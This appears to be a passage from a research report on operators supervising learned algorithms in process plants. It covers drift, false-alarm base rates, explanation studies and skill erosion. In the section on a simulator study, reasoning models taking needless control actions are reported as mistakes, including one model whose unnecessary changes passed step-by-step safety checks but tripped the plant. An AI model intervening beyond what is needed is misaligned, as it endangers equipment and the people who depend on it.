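A learned algorithm can become less accurate when the plant or its sensors change after training, even if its parameters stay the same. Engineers call this model drift. Suppose a maintenance crew gives the example tank a larger outlet valve, which passes 50 t/h when fully open. It now needs to be only 40 per cent open to pass 20 t/h. The detector still predicts 50 per cent, so the healthy tank scores 2.67, four times the leak's score with the old valve. The alarm will continue until somebody retrains the detector or changes the threshold.

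Retraining can also hide a fault. If the tank was already leaking when engineers collected the new data, the detector will treat an outflow of 18 t/h as normal for a feed of 20 t/h and stop reporting the leak. Operators therefore need to know when the training data were collected and what condition the plant was in at the time. They may also be the only people who know both that the detector has started to alarm and that a crew changed a valve last week.

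Drift in the sensors is harder to notice. Zech and colleagues report that many sensors in buildings fail silently and that calibration shifts over time. At the Toledo refinery, a detector trained on the old water gauge would have been based on the same out-of-date information the operators had.

### Why most alarms from a good detector can be false

Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of faults and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of healthy checks, and that a fault is present in one check out of every 1,000. In 100,000 checks, this gives:

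| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9 per cent. The detector is still useful, because an alarm raises the chance of a fault from 0.1 to 9 per cent, and the absence of an alarm makes a fault very unlikely. But an operator who takes "99 per cent" to mean that 99 of every 100 alarms are real will greatly overestimate the chance that an alarm is real. If the detector checked every three minutes, it would raise about five false alarms a day.

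The result depends on how common faults are in the plant. If only one check in 10,000 involved a fault, about 1 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be real. The result also depends on the alarm threshold. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders* sets the threshold so that 5 per cent of the errors in its validation data are above it. If those data are healthy and new readings resemble them, about 5 per cent of healthy checks will cause an alarm. At one fault per 1,000 checks, only about 2 per cent of alarms will then be real.

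Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring several high scores in a row before an alarm sounds, as Vyas and Mercangöz do. The benefit is limited because whatever makes one healthy reading look odd often affects the next one too.

An operator can also check an alarm separately, for example with a mass balance. Suppose the balance shows a mismatch for 90 per cent of real leaks and 5 per cent of false alarms. If all the real faults are leaks, a mismatch after an alarm raises the chance that the fault is real from 9 to about 64 per cent. This works only if the alarm and the mass balance are independent, and they are not if a faulty flow meter caused the alarm.

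### Which readings influenced the output?

Feature attribution scores each input by how much it contributed to an algorithm's output. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of calculating these scores for a neural network that identifies faults in the Tennessee Eastman process.

The first, SHAP, uses a method from game theory for dividing a prize among players. For each reading, it measures how much the network's output changes when the real value replaces a typical one, and averages this change over combinations of the other readings. Suppose a network's score for "leak" on the example tank is 0 with typical values, 0.3 with only the real outflow, 0.1 with only the real valve opening, and 0.8 with both. Adding the real outflow raises the score by 0.3 if it is added first and by 0.7 if it is added after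 the valve opening, so its share is the average, 0.5. The valve opening's share is the average of 0.1 and 0.5, which is 0.3, and the two shares add up to the full score of 0.8.

The second method, integrated gradients, moves all the readings gradually from a baseline to their real values. Each reading's score is its change from the baseline multiplied by the output's average sensitivity to that reading along the way.

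Gravanis and colleagues averaged the scores over the first 100 samples after each fault began and rescaled them. The table shows some of their results for two faults that the network identified with 99 per cent accuracy. Fault 11 is a random variation in the temperature of the cooling water entering the reactor, and fault 8 is a random variation in the composition of one of the feeds.

| Reading | Fault 11, integrated gradients | Fault 11, SHAP | Fault 8, integrated gradients | Fault 8, SHAP |
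|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | 4.34 | 5.74 | −0.39 | 0.93 |
| Reactor cooling water flow | 5.01 | 4.00 | 1.62 | 0.85 |
| Temperature of cooling water leaving the reactor | 2.11 | 0.65 | 6.37 | 1.60 |
| Compressor work | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.18 | 5.04 |
| Temperature of cooling water leaving the separator | 0.23 | 0.35 | −0.24 | 2.28 |
| Reactant A in the reactor feed | −0.18 | −0.34 | 0.39 | −0.13 |

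For fault 11, both methods point to the reactor's cooling. This makes physical sense, since warmer cooling water removes less heat, so the reactor warms up and the controller increases the water flow. But neither method identifies the cause, because the plant has no sensor for the temperature of the incoming water. The methods can score only the readings that the network receives, and here those are all effects of the fault.

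The same three cooling readings were important for most other faults that affect the reactor, including a sticking cooling water valve. An operator can therefore use the attribution to decide where to look, but can't identify the fault from it. To distinguish warm water from a sticking valve, the operator needs to know how the process behaves under each fault, for example whether the flow follows the controller's commands smoothly.

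Fault 8 is harder to interpret. SHAP scores the compressor highest, integrated gradients scores the cooling water leaving the reactor highest, and neither gives much weight to the amount of reactant A in the reactor feed. An operator would have to work out how a change in the feed could affect these readings. A different mixture may react at a different rate, which changes how much heat the reactor gives off and how much unreacted gas the compressor recycles. An operator who didn't know this might send a mechanic to inspect a healthy compressor.

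Gravanis and colleagues suggest that SHAP may be closer to the root cause for fault 8, because the readings it picked out deviated more from normal. They reason that the control system absorbs a fault's effects on readings further away. This rule can fail. In the example tank, the leak is in the tank itself, yet the level returns to normal while the valve on the outlet pipe stays displaced. In the autoencoder example, the largest squared error belonged to the inflow, the one flow reading that had not changed. Both measures are calculated correctly, but neither locates the leak.

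The two methods also give different scores for the same network's decisions, so whether a score is high depends partly on how the designer chose to define "contribution." Gravanis and colleagues judged the scores using their own knowledge of the process and did not test whether operators could do the same.

### Where plants use learned algorithms

By late 2026, several companies had reported using learned algorithms in working plants and giving them varying degrees of authority. In November 2026, Evonik described software at its sites in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium, that recommends efficient settings for separating 1-butene from similar hydrocarbons. The recommendations appear on a dashboard, and the operator decides whether to use them. Engineers simulated more than a million operating conditions and trained models to reproduce the results within seconds. They used simulations because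 past operating data cover only a fraction of a plant's possible states. Evonik reports that steam use per tonne of product fell by about 6 per cent in the first applications.

The ENEOS controller moves the valves itself. It ran for 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover, and Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption after a field test of almost a year. According to Control Global, it has been in use for more than four years and has cut steam use by about 40 per cent compared with manual control. ENEOS deliberately chose a task that conventional controllers had not solved, and it does not plan to replace conventional controllers that work well.

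In October 2025, Yokogawa reported that several learned controllers were running together at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they control acid gas removal. In early results, the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine, and operators intervened manually much less.

Programs that handle abnormal situations are at an earlier stage. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports a live proof of concept at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, United Arab Emirates. Honeywell expects AI agents to let less experienced operators run plants with knowledge comparable to a veteran's, but the announcement includes no test of this claim.

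All these reports come from suppliers, plant owners or coverage based on their statements. They show that learned algorithms can control real equipment for years. But they focus on savings and give no rates of missed faults or wrong recommendations, which are among the facts an operator most needs.

### Reasoning models compared with nine simple rules

*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, August 2026) measured such mistakes in a simulator. It gave reasoning models, which are language models that work through intermediate steps before answering, supervisory control of the Tennessee Eastman process.

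The model received a summary of the plant whenever a new alarm sounded, and at least every two hours. It chose one of 12 diagnoses and one action. It could change a setpoint, switch on extra control loops that engineers had already designed, follow an approved procedure, shut the plant down or do nothing. Software checked most actions by simulating the next six hours. Both the model and the checker could use a perfect simulation that included the fault, an advantage no real plant would have.

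Alhazmi ran each of 13 scenarios three times, with different measurement noise each time. In five scenarios the basic controllers could cope, so the right response was to do nothing. In another five the plant would shut down, or "trip", without help. In the remaining three the plant had to switch to a different product grade. For comparison, Alhazmi ran the same scenarios with the basic controllers alone, with the full conventional control system, and with a script of nine alarm-response rules that was given the same summary, actions and checks as the models.

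| Supervisor | Trips in 39 runs | Runs with needless action, out of 15 | Final diagnosis correct | Average production (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic controllers only | 15 | 0 | – | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 0 | 0 | – | 1,123 |
| Nine scripted rules | 0 | 4 | 8% | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high effort | 0 | 9 | 67% | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low effort | 1 | 7 | 69% | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 38% | 1,001 |
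| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 12 | 64% | 1,058 |

The models prevented nearly all the trips, but so did the nine rules, and the full conventional system also produced the most. Much of the models' success probably came from the control loops they could switch on. Their clear advantage over the rules was in diagnosis, but even there an operator could not rely on the first answer. Sonnet-5 at high effort was right at first in 10 of 39 runs and right at the end in 26. In 22 runs, it reached a correct diagnosis and kept it.

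The models' most common mistake was to act when they should have waited, which happened in 40 of the 60 runs where the plant needed no help. Neither instructions to show restraint nor a perfect six-hour forecast prevented this. Most of these interventions did no serious harm, but in one run GLM-5.2 made five changes in response to a disturbance that the basic controllers could have handled. The changes set off swings in the linked vessels and drained the stripper until the plant tripped, about seven hours after the last change. Each change had passed the safety check, which tested one action at a time and covered only the next six hours.

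In another run, GLM-5.2 correctly diagnosed a change in the feed composition, then changed its diagnosis to a feed loss that had not occurred. Its later actions overfilled the stripper. An operator who compared the new diagnosis with the feed flows might have questioned it. Alhazmi recommends blocking actions when the forecast shows that the plant will recover by itself, and requiring new physical evidence before a model changes a verified diagnosis.

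The contents of the summary also changed what the models did. At first it listed the target and measured product grades but not the difference between them. In one scenario Sonnet-5 took no action in any of the three runs, and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. When Alhazmi added the difference to the summary, without changing the model or its instructions, the model corrected the grade every time and the error fell to 0.2 points. An operator could not have discovered this by studying neural networks, but could have learned which deviations the summary stated from a one-page description of it.

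The study ran each model once for each combination of scenario and noise, in one simulated plant, and did not include human operators. Stronger models have come out since, so the error rates may already be out of date. An operator supervising a newer model would need error rates measured for that version, on faults like those in the operator's own plant.

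## Do explanations of a learned algorithm help people catch its mistakes?

Knowing an algorithm's error rate doesn't tell an operator whether a particular output is wrong. Designers hope that showing an explanation with each output will help operators judge it. So far the evidence is limited and mixed. In one small maintenance experiment, explanations helped people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, but a similar experiment found no clear effect. In a study of drone alerts, people shown explanations were more likely to abandon a correct judgement and follow a wrong verdict. The University of Toronto laboratory that ran both maintenance experiments reports on its *Human-AI Interaction* page that there is no consensus on which explanations, if any, help users.

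### Why overall accuracy can mislead

Suppose that an algorithm makes 100 diagnoses, of which 90 are correct. The numbers below are invented.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses that operators accept, out of 90 | 72 | 81 |
| Wrong diagnoses that operators accept, out of 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 77 | 83 |

Operators who are given explanations make more correct decisions overall, but they also accept more of the algorithm's mistakes. The explanations make them more likely to agree with the algorithm without making them better at supervising it. Experiments therefore need to report results separately for correct and incorrect outputs, and many do not.

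### What an explanation could reveal

Different explanations point the operator to different evidence. Suppose the outflow meter on the example tank reads 2 t/h low while the valve is still at 50 per cent. An algorithm wrongly reports a leak because less water seems to leave the tank than enters.

| Type of explanation | What the operator sees | Effect in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution (how much each reading contributed) | The outflow reading contributed most | The reading really is low, so the diagnosis looks right |
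| Normative (what is typical of the diagnosed state) | With a leak of this size, the valve is usually at 45 per cent | The valve is at 50 per cent, which doesn't fit |
| Contrastive (why this answer and not another) | Typical readings for a leak and for a faulty meter, side by side | The two differ in the valve position, so the operator knows what to check |
| Counterfactual (what would change the answer) | With an outflow reading of 20 t/h, the algorithm would report a healthy tank | The operator may think of the meter, but has no evidence against it |

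Designers implement these types in different ways, so the table shows what each could do at its best. The feature attribution correctly describes how the algorithm reached its answer, but it still makes the mistake look more convincing.

### Two experiments on machine maintenance

In the studies closest to industry, people judged the condition of hydraulic equipment with help from a machine learning program. Gentile summarizes two that he ran with Donmez and Jamieson, each with 24 participants, in *Publications*. In the first (2023), normative explanations shortened decision times and lowered participants' reported workload. Adding contrastive explanations also helped participants distinguish the program's correct estimates from its incorrect ones.

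This is the most direct evidence that an explanation can improve supervision, because people could not have achieved the same benefit just by agreeing more often. But the benefit came from the combination, so contrastive explanations might not work as well alone. In the second experiment (2025), adding counterfactual explanations reduced false alarms, and may have saved some time and effort. Fewer false alarms are an improvement only if people still find as many of the real mistakes. Gentile calls the improvements minor and advises caution.

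*An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe, 2021) found no clear benefit in a similar task. The participants were 24 chemical engineering students, ten of whom had worked in process operations. In each of 48 cases, the students judged whether a valve, pump or cooler was healthy, slightly faulty or broken. A program suggested an answer, and eight of its suggestions were wrong. The program had used the wrong readings in four of these and given the readings the wrong weights in the other four.

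Students always saw graphs of the sensor readings. Depending on the condition, they also saw the weight of each reading, the program's if-then rules, both or neither. When they saw the weights, their odds of accepting a correct suggestion were 1.61 times as high as with no explanation, and their odds of rejecting a wrong one were 1.43 times as high, but both differences could be due to chance. The other explanations had no clear effect either, and trust, workload and response time hardly changed.

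Each student saw only two wrong suggestions in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The 95 per cent interval for the effect of the weights on the odds of catching a mistake runs from a 40 per cent reduction to more than a tripling.

The explanations suited this task because they displayed the features and weights where the mistakes lay. But the researchers had taught everyone to work out the right answer from the sensor graphs and a table of thresholds, so a careful student could check every suggestion without an explanation.

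### Decision support in a simulated formaldehyde plant

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes a support system for a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The system is only partly learned. Its designers based a probability model on physical equations and expert knowledge, and used reinforcement learning to refine its advice.

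The model detects conflicting readings. Suppose the nitrogen controller is in automatic mode 90 per cent of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 10 per cent of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 9 per cent of the time. If they normally coincide only 1 per cent of the time, the model treats their occurring together as a conflict and checks whether a fault would explain it. An operator can check such a diagnosis by looking at the mode and the flow.

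In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), which used the same simulator, the support panel shows the root cause of a predicted failure and a shortened procedure before the alarm sounds. Participants who agree with the suggestion acknowledge it and then follow the steps.

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) analyzed how 87 people, mostly chemical engineering students, responded to alarms in this plant. One group had basic displays and paper procedures. The second also had prioritized alarms, the third had prioritized alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had all of this plus the AI support. Comparing the third and fourth groups, which had 21 people each, therefore shows the effect of the AI support.

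Every participant faced three scenarios. In one, the pressure controller on the methanol tank failed, and they had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In another, the main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to switch to a slow backup. In the hardest, a cooling fault set off many alarms. Only a field operator could repair the fault, and for 18 minutes participants had to keep the reactor from overheating. The table shows what changed with the AI support.

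| Measure | Pressure control fails | Nitrogen supply fails | Cooling fails, alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first reaction | Shorter | Shorter | No clear difference |
| Time to recover the plant | Shorter | Shorter | Not applicable |
| Number of alarms | Fewer | Fewer | No clear difference |
| Plant diagrams opened | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Share of participants who failed | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

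The AI support made people faster in the two easier scenarios, and in the nitrogen scenario it also made their adjustments more accurate and the consequences milder. It made little difference in the alarm flood. Amazu and colleagues estimated the chance of success in that scenario with two statistical models. With the first, the estimate was 36 per cent without the support and 31 per cent with it. With the second, it was 43 per cent without and 45 per cent with. Prioritizing the alarms, a much simpler aid, did reduce the failure rate in the alarm flood.

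These results do not show whether people would notice bad advice. The analysis doesn't separate correct from incorrect advice, and the designers built the system for these three scenarios, so its advice was probably right most of the time. No group received the recommended steps without the root cause, so the results also can't show how much the explanation contributed.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues found that the support improved performance and reduced workload, but that situation awareness may fall as people come to depend on its guidance. In the later analysis, participants who rated their own awareness highly were much more likely to succeed. This may be partly because people who have just lost control of a reactor are unlikely to rate their awareness highly.

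### Drone alerts: a dashboard and a conversation

An experiment from outside process control did include wrong outputs. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people, all with some experience with AI, to review the same 20 alerts from a program that detects cyberattacks on drones. The program had classified 14 of the alerts correctly and six incorrectly. The researchers chose alerts for which the program's stated confidence did not indicate whether it was right.

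A third of the participants saw only the program's verdict. Another third used a dashboard with feature attributions, counterfactuals and a tool for testing changes to the inputs. The rest got the same evidence by questioning a language model. The researchers recorded each person's judgement before and after using the interface.

| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
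| Agreed with the program | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Program right, person wrong at first: switched to the right answer | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Program wrong, person right at first: kept the right answer | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final decisions correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation raised accuracy, but someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 70 per cent. The group with the conversation scored barely higher than that, and the group without explanations scored lower.

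The third row shows evidence of over-reliance. When the program was wrong and people had first judged correctly, those with the conversation nearly always abandoned their own answer. This row covers at most six alerts per person, and the statistical tests compared all three groups at once, so the difference between the dashboard and the conversation is less certain than the effect of explanations in general.

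The dashboard looks better in the other rows. With the dashboard, agreement and accuracy both rose by 12 percentage points, which suggests that most of the additional agreement was with correct verdicts. With the conversation, agreement rose by 15 points but accuracy rose by only 9. Participants still rated the conversation as slightly more useful.

### When the explanation itself is wrong

An explanation can also misrepresent the algorithm, since most explanation methods only approximate how it works. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how much this matters, again outside process control. Two hundred people looked at charts of artificial time series and predicted whether a simulated AI would label each one A or B. Highlighting marked the stretch of the chart the AI had supposedly used, and it overlapped with the true stretch by 100, 85, 70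 or 55 per cent, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback, then made predictions for 20 more without it.

Predictions were less accurate at 70 and 55 per cent overlap than at 100, but no worse at 55 than at 70. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive, so it is unclear whether small errors in an explanation do harm. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants predicted the labels well. Some participants predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what the AI had used. Participants' ratings of their own understanding matched their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, so an operator who feels sure they understand an algorithm may be mistaken.

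The experiment measured whether people could predict the AI's answer, not whether they could tell if the answer was right. An operator may correctly predict that a detector will report a leak and still not know whether the tank is leaking.

Baer and colleagues also review three experiments in which researchers gave people deliberately wrong explanations. Morrison and colleagues found that the wrong explanations made people, especially non-experts, less accurate at identifying birds. Spitzer and colleagues found the same for human-AI teams classifying architectural styles, and the participants also did worse afterwards when they worked alone. Cabitza and colleagues reported a similar pattern with logic puzzles. A misleading explanation can therefore leave a person with wrong ideas about the task as well as a wrong answer.

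### Checking, persuasion or lost time?

Explanations could affect supervision in at least three ways. They may give operators something to check against the plant, make the algorithm's answer more convincing whether or not it is true, or take up time that operators would otherwise spend on the raw measurements.

Persuasion has the most support. People in the drone study abandoned correct judgements more often when they had explanations, and most often when the explanations were fluent text. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a coherent narrative makes uncertainty less noticeable. In Zhang's experiments with simple decision tasks, lay users relied too much on AI recommendations when decisions were hard and after repeated use. Common feature-based explanations did not effectively prevent this. Both conditions are worrying for a control room, where the same operators use the same algorithm every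 day and need it most in difficult situations.

The first maintenance experiment is the best evidence that explanations help people check an algorithm, because contrastive explanations helped people tell right estimates from wrong ones. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) provides further support from a 628-person experiment outside process control. Its explanations addressed the difference between the AI's choice and the one a person would probably have made, and they improved people's ability to decide without help more than one-sided explanations did. Deciding well without help isn't the same as catching an AI's mistakes, but someone who can do the task alone is better placed to notice them.

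Few of the data show whether explanations take time away from looking at the raw readings. In the formaldehyde plant, people with AI support opened about as many plant diagrams as people without it, and in the students' maintenance task explanations did not lengthen response times. Neither measure shows how long anyone looked at the raw readings. The strongest hint comes from conventional automation, where the nuclear crews with extra displays for an automatic start-up noticed fewer deviations in the plant. An eye-tracking experiment could settle whether explanations of a learned algorithm draw attention away in the same way.

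Whether an explanation mainly helps people check the algorithm's output or mainly persuades them to accept it probably depends on what it contains. In the tank example, the feature attribution includes only the reading that caused the algorithm's mistake, while the normative and contrastive explanations also include the valve position, which the operator can compare with the plant. This would fit the experimental results, but the studies used different tasks and participants, so the type of explanation may not be why their results differ.

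### Does knowing the process change the effect?

An operator can use the valve position in this way only if they know what it means. We can therefore reasonably expect explanations to help people who know the process more, and mislead them less, than people who don't. The bird experiment suggests this, since wrong explanations harmed non-experts most. So does Vicente's finding that engineers gained more reliably from balance graphics than people without a scientific education.

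The plant and maintenance studies can't confirm it. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues taught all their students the same method to reduce the influence of what each already knew. In the formaldehyde study, neither training nor familiarity helped predict who would fail, but nearly all the participants were early in their careers. Comparing students with operators who have twenty years at the plant might give a different result.

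Expertise could also make an operator quicker to accept a wrong diagnosis if the explanation cites the symptoms the operator would have looked for. The air traffic controllers similarly preferred advice that matched their own way of working.

General knowledge of AI does not seem to be a reliable safeguard. Everyone in the drone study had some, yet those who had the conversation kept only 11 per cent of their correct judgements when the program was wrong. The study had no group without this knowledge, so it can't show whether the knowledge helped. General knowledge of AI also differs from knowing a particular algorithm's weaknesses, such as that a certain detector misses faults whose effects have settled.

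### Raw measurements or an explanation?

If explanations are so persuasive, it might be better to show operators the raw readings and let them judge. None of these experiments tested this directly by giving one group the readings and another an explanation.

The drone study comes closest to testing whether raw data helps. Dashboard users kept more of their correct judgements and were slightly more accurate than people who used the language model. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the dashboard's raw telemetry and logs may have encouraged people to inspect the data, while the language model gave them a finished summary. But the dashboard also contained explanations, and the group without explanations saw only the verdict, so the study can't isolate the effect of the raw data. The students' maintenance task is also suggestive, because people who had the sensor graphs and knew how to use them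 gained little, if anything, from an added explanation.

A raw measurement is most useful as a check when the algorithm did not use it. If the algorithm used a reading from a faulty sensor, its explanation and the reading on the screen will contain the same error, so the operator needs an independent check such as a sight glass.

To use raw measurements, an operator has to know which ones to look at and have time to do it. During an alarm flood with 40 or more readings, an explanation that directs the operator to two of those readings could be valuable even if the operator then ignores its conclusion. Designers could test this by showing the relevant readings first and the algorithm's diagnosis only after the operator has made a judgement.

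### What researchers have not compared

None of these studies compared people trained in the process with people trained in the algorithm while giving both groups the same faults and explanations, so they can't show which training would make an operator better at catching a learned algorithm's mistakes. None of them followed working operators over months of using an algorithm that is nearly always right, which is when over-reliance is most likely to develop.

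A useful experiment would include different kinds of mistake, because training on the process and training on the algorithm should help with different ones. When an algorithm reports a leak although the tank's valve has not moved, operators who understand the process are more likely to notice the error. When a detector misses a leak because the readings have settled, knowing the process is enough to recognise the mismatch between the flows, but operators who know that the detector can miss such leaks have a reason to look for it. The experiment would also need far more than two wrong outputs per person in each condition, and it would have to count separately how often each group rejected wrong outputs and how often it rejected correct ones.

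## How does automation erode process knowledge, and what preserves it?

An operator who checks an algorithm's diagnosis against a valve position has to remember where the valve normally sits. Operators learn and refresh that kind of knowledge by running the plant, but automation takes over most of that work.

Experiments partly support the worry that automation erodes process knowledge. In one laboratory task, people who had controlled a system by hand noticed changes in it sooner than people who had only watched it. In another study, students' performance fell by about half after advanced controllers did the work for them for two weeks. The evidence on experienced operators is thinner, and an experiment with licensed nuclear crews did not find the harm expected from laboratory studies. People seem to keep the skills they practise, while training with automation failures mostly makes them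 more careful.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes designers who regard operators as unreliable and automate as much as they can. Operators are left with the tasks the designers did not know how to automate, which often include dealing with abnormal situations. Their remaining job is to monitor the automation and take over when it cannot handle a situation.

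When an operator has to take over from the automation, something is probably wrong with the plant. The usual actions may not work, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day. But operators used to get their practice by controlling the plant on ordinary days, and the controllers now do that work.

Operators also have trouble monitoring an automated plant. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happened. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to log readings is a weak safeguard, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if engineers installed a computer because it can process more factors, and faster, than a person can, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and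 can only judge whether they look acceptable.

The half-hour limit may not apply to control rooms like those Mumaw, Roth and colleagues studied, where the displays were full of changes. But the argument about lost practice doesn't depend on that limit. Because operators of a less reliable system get practice from its frequent alarms, Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training.

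In a 2017 tribute with the same main title, *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch judged these problems still unresolved and counted about 1,800 scholarly works that had cited Bainbridge's original by late 2016. Citations show how persuasive people find the argument, but experiments are needed to test whether operators lose what Bainbridge expected them to lose.

### Three things an operator can lose

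Bainbridge treats manual skill, long-term knowledge and an up-to-date picture of the plant separately:

| What weakens | What it is for | How automation weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual skill | Moving the plant to a new state smoothly, with few actions | The size and timing of adjustments get worse without use |
| Long-term process knowledge | Diagnosing faults and inventing responses to unfamiliar ones | People recall most easily what they use often |
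| Current picture of the plant | Acting quickly when something changes | Operators build it from the predictions and decisions they make while controlling |

Even an expert may not know what the process is doing on a given shift. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over from a failed controller may have to act without that preparation.

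Losing manual skill can also make diagnosis harder. Suppose the level in the example tank is 1.8 m, the valve is in manual, and the operator needs to add 2 tonnes to bring the level back to 2.0 m. Closing the valve from 50 to 40 per cent lets out 16 t/h while 20 t/h flows in, so the level should reach 2.0 m in half an hour. If the tank is leaking at 2 t/h, the level will be only 1.9 m by then. An operator who knows the usual timing has a reason to suspect a fault.

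An operator who is out of practice might close the valve to 25 per cent. Without a leak, the level would reach 2.0 m in 12 minutes, and reopening the valve six minutes late would take it to 2.1 m. The operator would then have to correct the overshoot, and it would be hard to tell the effects of a small leak from those of the corrections. Bainbridge makes the more general point that operators whose skill has faded can't easily tell whether the plant's response results from a fault or from their own misjudgement.

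Process knowledge learned in a classroom is especially easy to lose. Bainbridge expected people to understand and remember little of it without practical exercises, because they would have no experience of recalling it during the task. The problem was less severe in the first automated plants because former manual operators ran them. Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants relied on skills that later generations would not have, and most of those operators have since retired.

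### Do people learn more by controlling than by watching?

In *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens tested this with 18 male students and a moving target on a screen. Some used a control stick to keep a cursor on the target, while others watched an autopilot do it. From time to time, the cursor began to respond more like a heavy object that keeps sliding after a push, and the students pulled a trigger when they noticed the change.

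Students who controlled the cursor detected the changes faster and more accurately than those who watched. Each of the three groups then did a second set of three daily sessions:

| First three days | Next three days | Effect of the earlier experience |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Watched | Better detection than people new to watching |
| Watched | Watched | No improvement |
| Watched | Controlled | An advantage on the first test day, gone by the second |

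The difference in the first comparison, between controlling and watching, could simply reflect the feel of the stick, since people who have to push it differently get an extra clue. That doesn't explain the top row of the table, where the students no longer held the controls and still did better. They had apparently learned something from controlling that students who only watched had not. In a later journal article, *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, Kessel and Wickens (1982) concluded that monitors with manual experience rely on different cues from monitors without it.

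This is good evidence for hands-on training, but the students learned how a cursor responds over a few seconds. A process plant can take minutes or hours to respond, and a leak is a different kind of fault from a change in handling. The students also switched roles within a week, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would last through years of monitoring.

Other experiments suggest that people detect failures better when they watch an automatic system than when they control it manually. A review by MITRE, a US research organisation, describes such findings, including some by Ephrath and Curry. One possible reason is that controlling takes attention. When Kessel and Wickens gave their students a second task, detection suffered somewhat more among those who were controlling than among those who were watching.

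People may get some of the benefit without being given more control. In *Active Participation in Highly Automated Systems* (Idaszak and Hulin, 1989), 112 male students worked in pairs, monitoring a simulated system of linked components while a film played nearby. Everyone had the same controls. The "active" group learned how to use the rules linking the components and was told that its goal was to correct values before an alarm appeared. The "passive" group was told that the computer would apply the rules and signal any deviation, so it didn't need to watch all the time.

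| Measure | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice a value at its limit | 6.7 s | 8.8 s |
| Time to notice an alarm | 3.1 s | 4.8 s |
| Score on a quiz about the film, out of 42 | 11.9 | 24.6 |

The instructions clearly changed where the students looked but had less effect on what they knew. When they drew the system from memory, the active group remembered only about one more component value than the passive group. The effect on diagnosing a later failure was also weak and depended on whether the partners talked to each other. Idaszak and Hulin had practically invited the passive group to watch the film, so the differences are partly due to people following instructions. Even so, a manager who tells operators that the alarms will take care of everything can expect them to monitor less.

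### Two weeks with advanced process control

Refiners have suspected for more than a decade that advanced process control, which includes the predictive controllers described earlier, erodes operators' skills. Some companies had begun switching it off for a week at a time on little more than a hunch, so the Center for Operator Performance, a research collaboration of plant owners, control system suppliers and academics, commissioned a study from James Henry at Lamar University in Texas.

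Henry trained engineering students for about three weeks to run a simulated debutanizer, a distillation column that separates butane and lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones. The students then ran it with advanced control on for some periods and off for others. Dave Strobhar, the centre's founder, reported the results in Chemical Processing's interview *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023). After one week with advanced control on, students had lost about 10 per cent of their skill. After two weeks, their accuracy had fallen from about 60 to about 30 per cent, and it stayed at that level over longer periods of up to six weeks.

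Strobhar did not say how many students took part or what the accuracy score measured. If it measured control, the study doesn't show that the students also became worse at diagnosis, which Landeweerd found to be a separate ability. The students had also only just learned the task, but Strobhar expects working operators to show the same pattern with different numbers, because that has happened in the centre's other comparisons. A rapid early loss that later slows is still plausible, since an experiment on manual tracking found the same pattern over six months without practice.

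Comparison with a third group that spent the two weeks on holiday would show whether watching advanced control preserves any skill. If the holiday group forgot just as much, watching taught the students nothing about the column. If it forgot more, watching does preserve some skill, and a better display of the controller's moves might preserve more. Either result would be more useful to a training department than another measurement of how much skill is lost.

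### Does more automation make failures worse?

Automation can improve fault management while it is working. In an experiment on a simulated process, people with automated assistance dealt with faults faster, took fewer control actions and looked up less information than people working manually. They also rated the work as easier, although their cardiovascular measurements and performance on a second task did not indicate a lower workload.

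Looking up less information is efficient when the assistance is right, but it could leave the operator knowing less about the plant if the assistance fails. In this experiment, though, people with a high level of automation looked up as much information as people with a medium level, which suggests that they kept paying attention.

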